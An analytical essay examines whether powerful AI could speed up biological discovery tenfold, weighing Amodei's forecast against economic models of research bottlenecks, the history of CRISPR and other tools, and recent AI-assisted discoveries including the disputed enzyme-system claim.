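The ceiling could be 2, 16 or absent, depending on the elasticity. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, opens with Amodei's passage on the marginal returns to intelligence. For evidence on the elasticity, Jones cites his 2019 work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The elasticity was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one.

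Taken at face value, that would place the typical field in the least favourable column of the table. But the study estimated the elasticity from differences among researchers, as Jones acknowledges. He argues that the same principles apply to machines. They may, but one researcher making up for another's weakness is different from a brilliant design making up for a missing experiment.

Extrapolation is also risky. With equal weights and fixed experiments, doubling intelligence raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 39% at 0.8. A modest error in the data could hide that difference, but as intelligence keeps growing, output levels off at 2 times its starting level in the first case and 16 times in the second. Past research includes plenty of variation between good and very good scientists, but nothing like a thousandfold increase in the supply of thinking.

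Jones also argues from history that the elasticity must be low. With a computer, an economist can now run in a minute a calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He draws similar lessons from telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins but hasn't greatly sped up drug design as a whole.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the result also depends on how much of the research the improved task made up. Suppose arithmetic had a weight of 2% in some field and the elasticity was exactly 1, so that output had no ceiling. A trillionfold improvement in arithmetic would still multiply the field's output by only 1.7. The history of computing shows that greatly improving a small part of research does little for the whole, but powerful AI would improve many parts at once.

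Estimates from outside science are even less relevant. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, but that describes the production of goods and services in general. The paper also notes that this elasticity changes when firms can change which tasks they automate, and something similar probably happens in research. Amodei's claim that intelligence "routes around" its limits amounts to saying that the elasticity is higher over a decade than over a year, which no estimate cited here tests.

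Jones suggests a better approach, which is to define a research outcome, break the work into tasks, and then deliberately vary the inputs to each task to see how the result changes. The answer could differ between fields. In AI development, for instance, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the strength of bottlenecks as depending on how much computing power, data and people complement one another.

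### How much of the work AI takes over

In Jones's model, unlike the fixed-experiment formula, a laboratory can change how it spends its budget. Suppose it spends half its money on thinking and half on experiments, with an elasticity of 0.5. If thinking becomes free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on experiments and run twice as many, which raises the ceiling on output from 2 to 4. This assumes that laboratory space, animals and technicians are available at the old price, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so if every laboratory tries to expand at once.

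Even with a flexible budget, the limits can be severe. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. Jones calculates that if all of them became infinitely productive while people kept doing the same tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI could do only half of what those inputs do, because the rest are things like buildings, centrifuges and materials, progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.44.

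The results are very different when AI takes over tasks from people. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely productive AI accelerates research at most fourfold if it takes over a quarter of human research tasks, but up to 225-fold if it takes over 90%. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over roughly half of the tasks, however intelligent it is. Beyond that point, AI can be much less productive and still give a tenfold acceleration if it takes over more tasks. At 60% of human tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive, but at 80%, about 10 times is enough.

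Jones concludes that, at this elasticity, Amodei's country of geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer. That share is hard to count for Amodei's virtual biologist, an AI that designs experiments and tells technicians what to do. Amodei counts the research as the AI's work, but in Jones's model the technician's part is still a human task that can hold up everything else. Robots could do that part, but then the forecast depends on how soon laboratories have enough of them.

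The calculations also describe only the initial jump in the rate of progress, because they hold existing discoveries constant. Jones notes that in economic growth and computer chips, further progress has become harder as past progress accumulates. If biology behaves the same way, a tenfold jump in the first year would shrink in later years. A forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress, however, requires the higher rate to last.

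### Weak links in models of economic growth

Economists who model economic growth have reached similar conclusions by assuming "weak links", which are essential tasks that limit total output when they improve slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, builds on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, but people don't buy proportionately more of them, so spending moves towards whatever remains expensive. Growth then depends more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" than on what the economy already does well.

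In one example from Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation without reaching it. Growth stays steady. Workers do a shrinking share of the work but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are the scarce ones. Aghion and colleagues argue that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

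In Jones and Tonetti's model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task. They fit the model to American data and find that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had still become better at the tasks they already did, private-sector productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023.

They then simulate future growth, though their draft is preliminary and the numbers may change. If AI continues past patterns of automation, economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than the people who build it. But a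 survey of this literature in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

These models are about national income, so they don't directly contradict Amodei. Biology could advance ten times faster while construction and schooling barely changed. The choice of weak links in a model also matters. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. By Amodei's definition, powerful AI would make those decisions too, so the weak links would have to be elsewhere, mostly in physical work, waiting and institutions.

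Benjamin Jones points out that people depend on many organ systems and that the failure of any one can kill them. Greatly extending healthy life would therefore require success against cancer, heart disease, dementia, diabetes and many other diseases. If AI sped up research on most of these tenfold but made little headway on one, that disease would increasingly determine how long people lived. Such a weak link would be a bigger obstacle to the doubled lifespan Amodei predicts than to preventing any single disease.

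### MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach almost the same acceleration as Amodei by looking at the growth of research effort. They write that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. AI adds little to the total while its base is small, but once its contribution rivals that of humans, the total begins to grow at something like AI's rate. They conclude that this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

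Their estimate of AI's growth combines several trends. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, add perhaps another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Together, these trends improve the best models as much as a more than thirtyfold annual increase in training compute would. Growth in the hardware available for running models also increases the number of copies that can run.

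Suppose AI and human researchers supply equal amounts of cognitive labour, and AI's supply then grows twentyfold in a year while the human supply stays the same. The total rises from 2 units to 21, or about tenfold. In the table above, a tenfold increase in intelligence with experiments fixed multiplies output by 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 2.7 at 0.8. Another year of the same growth would add very little output at 0.5 and roughly double it at 0.8. The trends are therefore good evidence that cognitive labour will become abundant, but a century of progress in a decade also requires either a high elasticity or growth in the other inputs.

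MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede the objection about bottlenecks. They expect the largest speed-ups in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less explosive progress where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in high-energy physics and drug development. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about technology in general, because fast fields can make up for slow ones. It gives less support to Amodei, whose main predictions are about medicine and depend heavily on drug development.

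They also argue that the intelligence explosion would lead to explosive industrial expansion. If so, the other inputs would not stay fixed for long, since an economy that can build robots and factories rapidly can presumably build laboratories too. But if the expansion takes five years to reach biology, it comes too late for the shorter version of Amodei's forecast and leaves only half the time for the longer one.

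### Liang's 90/10 split

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses Amdahl's law to defend Amodei's timeline. The paper is mainly about how much human effort AI-assisted work needs. It divides a task into many small decisions and calls a decision novel if the AI cannot infer what the person wants. If a constant share of decisions is novel, a task twice as long needs about twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces the effort per decision but doesn't change this proportionality.

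Liang then applies the idea to the country of geniuses. In this account, most scientific work is routine: running assays (laboratory tests), screening compounds, optimising protocols and analysing data. The rest is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the results of the previous one. If about 90% of the work is routine and 10% is insight, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to about tenfold. That would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, and Liang concludes that Amodei's estimate is consistent with the model.

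But the assumed split determines the limit. With 95% routine work the limit would be 20, and with 80% it would be 5. Liang cites no measurement of how biologists divide their time between the two kinds of work, so the agreement with Amodei's figure is not independent evidence for it.

The limit of ten also requires routine work to take no time. Liang describes a tenfold acceleration of routine work as plausible, for which the formula gives an overall speed-up of only 5.3. Fifty years of progress would then take 9.5 years, which is still inside Amodei's window, but a hundred years of progress would take 19.

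More fundamentally, Liang and Amodei disagree about which part of research is hard to speed up. Liang includes running assays in the routine 90%, but Amodei's first limit, the speed of the outside world, applies to that work. Liang says elsewhere that the model covers only cognitive effort, and that physical experiments and clinical trials add a separate delay, which may dominate in drug discovery. The calculation for the country of geniuses leaves out that delay.

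Amodei's system may be able to shorten the chain of insights that Liang treats as hard to speed up. Adding copies doesn't speed up the chain if each insight depends on the last, but making each copy think faster does. Liang accepts this for AI research, where a system thinking a hundred times faster than a person could compress a year of serial insight into a few days. In Amodei's scenario, the system could reach the insights quickly and then have to wait for the assays.

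A hypothetical ten-year project might take one year of insight and nine years of routine work, including four years of waiting for cells and animals. On Liang's accounting, the nine routine years could shrink to almost nothing, so the project would take about one year. On Amodei's account of the limits, the four years of waiting remain at first, and everything else goes up to a hundred times faster. The project then takes just over four years, which is about 2.5 times faster than before. For it to finish ten times faster, waiting could take up no more than about 11 months of the original ten years.

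## The case for discovering basic biological tools ten times faster

Amodei bases his tenfold figure on the history of a small class of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, advanced microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, optogenetics (making neurons fire with light) and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms immune cells to attack a chosen target such as a cancer. He guesses that biologists make perhaps one such discovery a year, and that together these arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks the rate of discovery could rise tenfold or more with many more talented, creative researchers.

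Nobody seems to have measured the share of progress that comes from these tools, and the forecast depends heavily on how much the rest speeds up. If half of all progress became ten times faster and the other half stayed the same, biology as a whole would move only 5.5 times faster. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, just inside the predicted range, but five years would bring only about 27. Amodei addresses this shortfall by claiming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the tools.

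He gives four reasons for thinking that talent is what limits the rate. The same few people often make these discoveries, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, successful projects tend to be small and neglected, and most of the discoveries don't depend on one another.

### Skill, luck and status

Some names recur in Amodei's examples. Karl Deisseroth, Edward Boyden, Feng Zhang and two others wrote a 2005 paper that helped launch optogenetics. Deisseroth's laboratory later developed CLARITY, which makes brain tissue transparent. Boyden's laboratory developed expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show finer detail, and Zhang's was among the first to edit human cells with CRISPR.

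Luck alone would seldom produce this. If 100 major discoveries fell at random among 10,000 equally capable researchers, the chance that anyone made at least two would be only about 39%.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, tried to separate luck from ability using the citation records of thousands of scientists. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in his or her sequence of papers. They could reproduce the records by giving each scientist a number, Q, that stays roughly constant throughout a career. In their model, a paper's citations after ten years equal Q multiplied by a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone.

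The draws varied more than Q did, but a modest difference in Q still has a large effect on how often the rarest successes happen. Suppose the logarithm of the draw has a standard deviation of 1, and one scientist's Q is 2.7 times the average. To reach a certain level of impact, an average scientist needs a draw three standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 740 papers. The better scientist needs a draw only two standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 44 papers, or 17 times as often. A few people could therefore make discoveries repeatedly even though luck accounts for most of the variation between papers.

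But Q captures anything that stays constant about a scientist, including a famous name and a rich laboratory. Recognition tends to attract more recognition, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above or just below the cut-off. Despite nearly equal scores, the winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years. Deisseroth, Boyden and Zhang also worked together early in their careers, so their later successes are not three independent signs of talent.

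Deaths provide a better test of how much individuals matter. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined what happened after 112 eminent life scientists died while still active. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. That is a real loss, but smaller than one would expect if a few people drove the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that researchers who had never worked with the dead star published more in the star's field afterwards, and that many of their papers became highly cited. A lack of room for newcomers may therefore explain some of what looks like a shortage of talent.

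### When several people find the same thing

Two groups often make the same discovery independently in the same year, which should seldom happen if the discovery needs a rare mind. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus and natural selection. Merton later argued that a genius is someone who alone makes many discoveries that several lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them. Such a genius still saves time, but a thousand of them would mostly duplicate one another's work.

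How often two research groups independently make the same discovery at about the same time gives a rough idea of how much time extra talent could save. Suppose that once a discovery becomes possible, groups make it at a constant average rate, and that each group takes a year to publish. If a second group makes the same discovery within that year in half of all cases, the rate must be about 0.69 a year, so the average wait between a discovery becoming possible and being made is 1.4 years. Ten times as many groups would shorten that wait by about 1.3 years. If a second group makes the same discovery within the year in only 5% of cases, the average wait is about 20 years, and ten times as many groups would shorten it by about 18.

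No such percentage exists for the kind of tool Amodei has in mind. Several groups were working towards optogenetics in the early 2000s, and separate groups made simultaneous discoveries more than once in the history of CRISPR. However, lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out those that are possible today but nobody has made, and Amodei thinks there are hundreds of these.

### CRISPR's 25 years

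CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He writes that people had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. In the 1980s, though, they knew only about an odd pattern in some DNA, and nobody knew it was connected to immunity.

Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* when they found five nearly identical stretches of 29 DNA letters, separated by spacers of 32 letters. They reported the pattern in 1987 and said they did not know what it was for. Francisco Mojica, a microbiologist in Alicante, found similar repeats in other microbes during the 1990s, and by 2000 had found them in about twenty species.

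According to Eric Lander's history, *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with the DNA databases in 2003. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, but about two-thirds of those matched viruses or other mobile DNA that attacks the microbe carrying the spacer or its relatives. Mojica concluded that the spacers were fragments of past invaders, which bacteria keep as a kind of immune memory. Several journals rejected his paper before it appeared in 2005, the same year two French groups published the same observation.

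In 2007, Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria add new spacers after surviving a virus, and that changing the spacers changes which viruses they resist. In 2008, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the CRISPR system targets DNA and pointed out that this could make it useful outside bacteria. Sylvain Moineau's group showed in 2010 that the system cuts DNA at precise places. In 2011, Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found a second small RNA molecule that the cutting enzyme, Cas9, requires. Charpentier's and Jennifer Doudna's groups put the parts together in a test tube in 2012 and programmed Cas9 to cut sequences of their choice. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius had submitted closely related work earlier but published it later. By January 2013, several laboratories had edited human cells.

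A rough sorting of the delay looks like this:

| Years | What was lacking | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to about 2000 | Enough sequenced bacteria and viruses to show where the spacers came from | Missing data |
| About 2000 to 2003 | A thorough comparison of spacers with viral DNA | Missed connection |
| 2003 to 2005 | A journal willing to publish the result | Lack of support |
| 2005 to 2012 | Proof of what the system does and which parts it needs | Missing experiments |

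Better reasoning about published knowledge could have saved perhaps three to five of the 25 years. A brilliant geneticist might have guessed in 1987 that the repeats were a defence against viruses. But the obvious test, deleting the repeats from *E. coli* and exposing the bacteria to a virus, would probably have shown no effect, because the standard laboratory strain normally keeps its CRISPR genes switched off.

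Amodei's virtual biologist would also direct experiments, so it could have shortened the seven years of CRISPR research from 2005 to 2012. Few laboratories worked on CRISPR then, and more good ones might have found the necessary parts in two or three years. This supports his case, but the time saved depends on laboratory work as well as insight.

### Other late discoveries

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen piece of DNA millions of times, fits Amodei's argument better. Biologists already had the enzymes and short DNA strands it requires when Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983. A group in Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory had described a similar process in 1971, but biologists could not yet easily read the DNA on either side of a gene, which they need to do to make the right short strands. Fast sequencing methods arrived in 1977, so biologists overlooked a practical version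 of PCR for perhaps five years.

Optogenetics uses light to control chosen neurons. Francis Crick suggested in 1999 that light would be ideal for this, but biologists did not describe a suitable light-sensitive protein, found in algae, until 2003. The first papers on using it in neurons came out two years later. More geniuses might have looked for such a protein sooner, but they could not have saved much time after it was described.

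Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that useful connections can go unnoticed in the literature. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others, which did not cite them, reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and white, have unusually viscous blood. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A system that has read the whole literature should be very good at finding such connections. But a treatment for Raynaud's is much less significant than a new gene editor, and one case does not show that hundreds of major tools could be found this way.

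Amodei also attributes many delays to a lack of support, citing the inventor of mRNA vaccines. Katalin Karikó worked for years at the University of Pennsylvania without winning major grants, and the university demoted her in 1995. In 2005, she and Drew Weissman published their work on preventing the immune system from attacking artificial RNA, but it attracted little attention at first. Karikó had the idea and the skill but couldn't convince funders. AI advisers might judge such proposals better, but funders would still have to trust their advice. A country of geniuses could also make the problem worse by producing far more promising proposals than laboratories can test.

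### Counting the small projects that failed

Amodei's third observation is that successful projects are often "scrappy" or were afterthoughts, which suggests to him that ingenuity matters more than money. But people write histories of the small projects that worked. To learn whether small projects are better, we also have to count the ones that failed.

For example, suppose biologists run 1,000 small projects and 20 large ones, and each large project costs as much as 50 small ones. Eight of the small projects and two of the large ones lead to major discoveries. Small projects then account for 80% of the discoveries, even though a large project is about twelve times as likely to succeed. Both kinds cost the same in total, so small projects also produce four times as many discoveries per dollar. But if there were another 9,000 small projects that failed without being recorded, the large projects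 produced two and a half times as many discoveries per dollar as the small ones.

Some studies do include the less successful work. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared Canadian researchers with grants of different sizes and found that those with more money had only slightly more impact. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited instead of the work that came before it, while large teams more often extended existing ideas. Both results support Amodei, although neither study could count unpublished experiments.

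Genome sequencing, also on his list, suggests the opposite. The Human Genome Project cost about three billion dollars. McCarty notes that the price of sequencing a human genome then fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, and much of that fall came from companies spending heavily on machines and chemistry. Clever ideas were essential, but neglected side projects alone probably would not have made sequencing cheap by now.

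Even if small projects are better value, they may succeed because there are so many of them. If each one costs little but is unlikely to work, biology needs more of them, which requires more benches and technicians as well as more ideas.

### How independent the discoveries are

Amodei thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could work on them at the same time. At a normal pace of one discovery a year, fitting a century of progress into ten years requires about a hundred discoveries. He expects that hundreds remain to be made, which would be enough.

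Two discoveries can be independent of each other and still depend on the same earlier one. Neither optogenetics nor CRISPR editing depended on the other, but both required biologists who could read and copy DNA. McCarty argues that new tools ultimately come from a deeper understanding of how cells work. If he is right, many future tools may depend on the same missing knowledge, in which case researchers could not start on all of them at once.

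A historical survey could test Amodei's view. For each of, say, 50 major tools, historians would list the earlier discoveries it needed and measure the time between the last of those and the tool's invention. Long gaps would mean that someone clever enough could have invented many of the tools sooner. By my count, the gap was about two years for optogenetics, about five for PCR and one for CRISPR editing, if the last discovery CRISPR editing needed was the RNA that Charpentier's group found in 2011. These are famous cases and far too few to settle the question, but they suggest shorter gaps than Amodei implies.

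AI developers could run a different test by training a model only on text written before 2000 and asking it to propose new biological tools. If its best hundred ideas included several that biologists have since developed, that would be good evidence that those ideas could have been found with what was known at the time. The developers would also have to count the plausible proposals that turned out to be wrong, since testing each of those would have taken laboratory time.

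Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said that scientific progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". The quote supports the emphasis on tools, but Brenner ranks ideas last.

### More researchers for the same results

If talented people were the main constraint, the enormous growth of research should have sped up discovery. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. The paper measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers.

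Medicine shows a similar pattern. Between 1970 and the mid-2010s, research effort on new drugs grew about ninefold, but approvals per unit of effort fell about fivefold, so the number of new drugs a year less than doubled. Bloom and colleagues also compared research effort with the years of life saved by falling death rates. By this measure, productivity fell for heart disease and breast cancer. For cancer as a whole, it fell only slightly when they measured effort by all publications, but considerably more when they counted clinical trials.

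This affects the size of Amodei's task, because unaided human scientists would put in steadily more effort to make the next century's progress. A fivefold fall in productivity over 45 years is about 3.5% a year. If productivity falls because the easier discoveries come first, and effort grows by 3.5% a year to compensate, the next hundred years of progress will take about 920 times today's annual effort. Fitting that into ten years requires about 92 times today's effort every year, and fitting fifty years of progress into five requires about 27 times. A tenfold acceleration therefore requires much more than ten times the effort. Millions of copies of the AI might supply that much thinking, but effort in this study also includes laboratories and materials.

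One reply is that research has added many average scientists but few exceptional ones. If only exceptional scientists make the discoveries that matter, adding average ones would raise measured effort without producing many more discoveries, even if ideas had not become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues adjust for quality by dividing spending by wages, which counts a better-paid researcher as more than one person. This adjustment is only partial, because universities do not pay their best scientists in proportion to their discoveries.

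The reply works only if some discoveries are beyond average researchers, however many of them try. Otherwise, greater numbers can make up for less talent. In the illustration above, the scientist with the higher Q was 17 times as likely as an average one to write an exceptionally influential paper, so 17 average scientists would do equally well. Under that model, nine times as many average researchers should still produce about nine times as many breakthroughs. Some mathematics may be beyond average researchers, but the repeated simultaneous findings about CRISPR make this less convincing for biological tools. The number of exceptional scientists has surely grown too, as research has opened to women and to many more countries.

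Benjamin Jones's work on what he calls the burden of knowledge gives Amodei a better argument. As knowledge accumulates, people take longer to reach the frontier and must specialise more narrowly, so they miss connections between fields. An AI model learns many fields at once, and developers can then copy it. If people's longer training and narrower specialisation explain much of the fall in productivity, AI could reverse part of it, but it would help much less if the remaining discoveries simply need bigger and more delicate experiments.

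### What AI systems have found so far

AI systems have begun to propose biological hypotheses that people then test in laboratories. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents built on its Gemini model to generate hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) reports three tests of the system. In one, it suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. In another, it suggested targets for treating liver scarring. Drugs aimed at some of those targets reduced signs of scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

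The remaining test used an unpublished result. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, at Imperial College London, had spent years working out that certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by borrowing tails from different viruses. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. But a paper the team published in 2023 already contained part of the answer, and Penadés said that the pieces were in the literature. The AI made the kind of connection Amodei describes, but people had chosen the question and produced all the evidence. It saved no time in this case because the team had already confirmed the explanation.

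Clinical Laboratory International describes another system, Robin, from a paper published in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse combined agents that search the literature with one that interprets laboratory results and proposes further experiments. Robin suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In experiments run by human researchers, the drug helped retinal cells in a dish clear away debris. The finding is useful, but it is a new use for a known drug rather than a new kind of tool.

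AI systems have also designed molecules. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* describes the Virtual Lab, in which AI agents planned a way to design small antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19. Pak, one of the researchers, called the plan creative but very reasonable. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that the company's models designed proteins with minimal human involvement after the first instructions, and that an average of over 20% of the designs bound to their targets across 15 targets. The rate ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on others. Most of the targets were well studied, and the company was testing its own product.

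### The enzyme system and the dispute over it

Anthropic has gone further and set up a laboratory to look for new biological tools. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company formed a research group that spring to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries such as CRISPR, and it links those words to Amodei's essay. The result is therefore unusually relevant to his argument, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome.

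The researchers told Claude to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search through 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and used about 210 million tokens, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. The agents collected more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, picked about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed these to 20.

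One agent noticed a series of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long, beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and wrote a report for the scientists. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the wider system, which includes the repeats and a second protein of unknown function.

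Epoch AI equates a day of human thought with 240,000 tokens, so the agents used the equivalent of 875 working days. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this type of analysis. On this rough comparison, the agents were much faster than a human expert but used many times more tokens than the expert's thinking would equal.

People did all the laboratory work. They first examined data other scientists published in 2022 on a virus that infects bacteria, and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains. They have not shown that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs or that the system can edit genes. The research had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced it.

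Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. His group says it had studied the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group also says it had been sharing its research with Claude. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* adds that the shared material included drafts of his dissertation. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks the model may have trained on information from it, but finds it more plausible that people gave the search more prior knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

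Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether Claude found the system independently. If it did, this is another simultaneous discovery, and biologists would soon have learned of the system from Copenhagen anyway. If information about Mestre's work influenced the search, the result is much weaker evidence of what AI can discover. Either way, comparing 21 hours with four years would be wrong, because Mestre's group presumably did much more in those four years than notice the repeats.

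The scientists who guided the search were also unusually expert users. According to Scripps News, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a blog post that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. He also noted that the lead author used to work in Doudna's laboratory. He thinks AI is better at searching large amounts of data for something rare than at making an imaginative breakthrough. But researchers first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern in DNA too, so a system that is only good at searching could still find the beginnings of major tools.

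Anthropic's later work on vaults raises similar questions about credit. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986 and still cannot explain. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude helped search a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria, as well as in viruses that infect bacteria. When scientists put candidate genes into *E. coli*, fifteen of the genes produced protein that could be purified, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. The team also worked out the structure of a particle formed by one of the viral proteins. It contains 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human vault.

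Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told *Science* that there were hints of the search results in earlier research, and that the real advance was the experimental proof. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money. That distinction matters for Amodei's argument because, if the money was mainly responsible, these results are evidence for high returns to laboratory spending at least as much as for high returns to intelligence.

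Human scientists have meanwhile found systems that are closer to being usable tools. In February 2025, Feng Zhang's team at MIT reported TIGR, a family of RNA-guided systems much more compact than CRISPR. According to MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies*, scientists can reprogram these systems to target any DNA sequence. Anthropic's enzyme system is at a much earlier stage, closer to where CRISPR was before anyone knew what its repeats did. Biologists took 25 years to get from discovering the first CRISPR repeats to gene editing, but they now have far more sequenced genomes and know what to look for, so AI alone would not explain faster progress this time.

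## Experiment time and discoveries that must come in order

Suppose a laboratory has ten incubators, each holding one experiment on human cells that takes 20 days. It finishes about 180 experiments a year. With 90 more incubators, it would finish about 1,800 a year, but each experiment would still take 20 days. The time an experiment takes is its latency, and the number of experiments the laboratory finishes in a year is its throughput.

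The new incubators are very useful to a biologist with 1,800 separate questions. They are less useful to one whose single question takes six rounds of experiments, because she can't design each round until she has seen the results of the previous one. Six rounds take 120 days however many incubators she has.

Extra incubators can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a project has eight steps that must come in order, an attempt at any step takes two months, and each attempt has a 10% chance of working. If the biologist makes one attempt at a time, she needs ten per step on average, so the project takes 160 months, or more than 13 years. If she tries 20 approaches at once, the chance that at least one works is 88%, and the project takes about 18 months, though she runs about 180 experiments instead of 80. This assumes that the approaches fail independently, which they may not if copies of one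 model design them all.

Better judgement also shortens the project. If half of the biologist's attempts worked, the project would take 32 months even with one attempt at a time, and she would run only 16 experiments. But neither better judgement nor more equipment could bring it below 16 months, because each of the eight steps takes at least one round. Amodei calls this minimum number of rounds "irreducible".

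### What a delay does to the forecast

How such a minimum affects the compressed 21st century depends partly on when the waiting happens. In the simplest case, all the waiting comes at the start. If biology makes no progress for L years and then advances at m times its old rate, the first T years bring m(T − L) years of progress at the old rate.

| Years before results arrive (L) | Rate needed afterwards for 100 years of progress in ten | Rate needed afterwards for 50 years of progress in five |
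|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11× | 12.5× |
| 3 | 14× | 25× |
| 5 | 20× | impossible |
| 8 | 50× | impossible |

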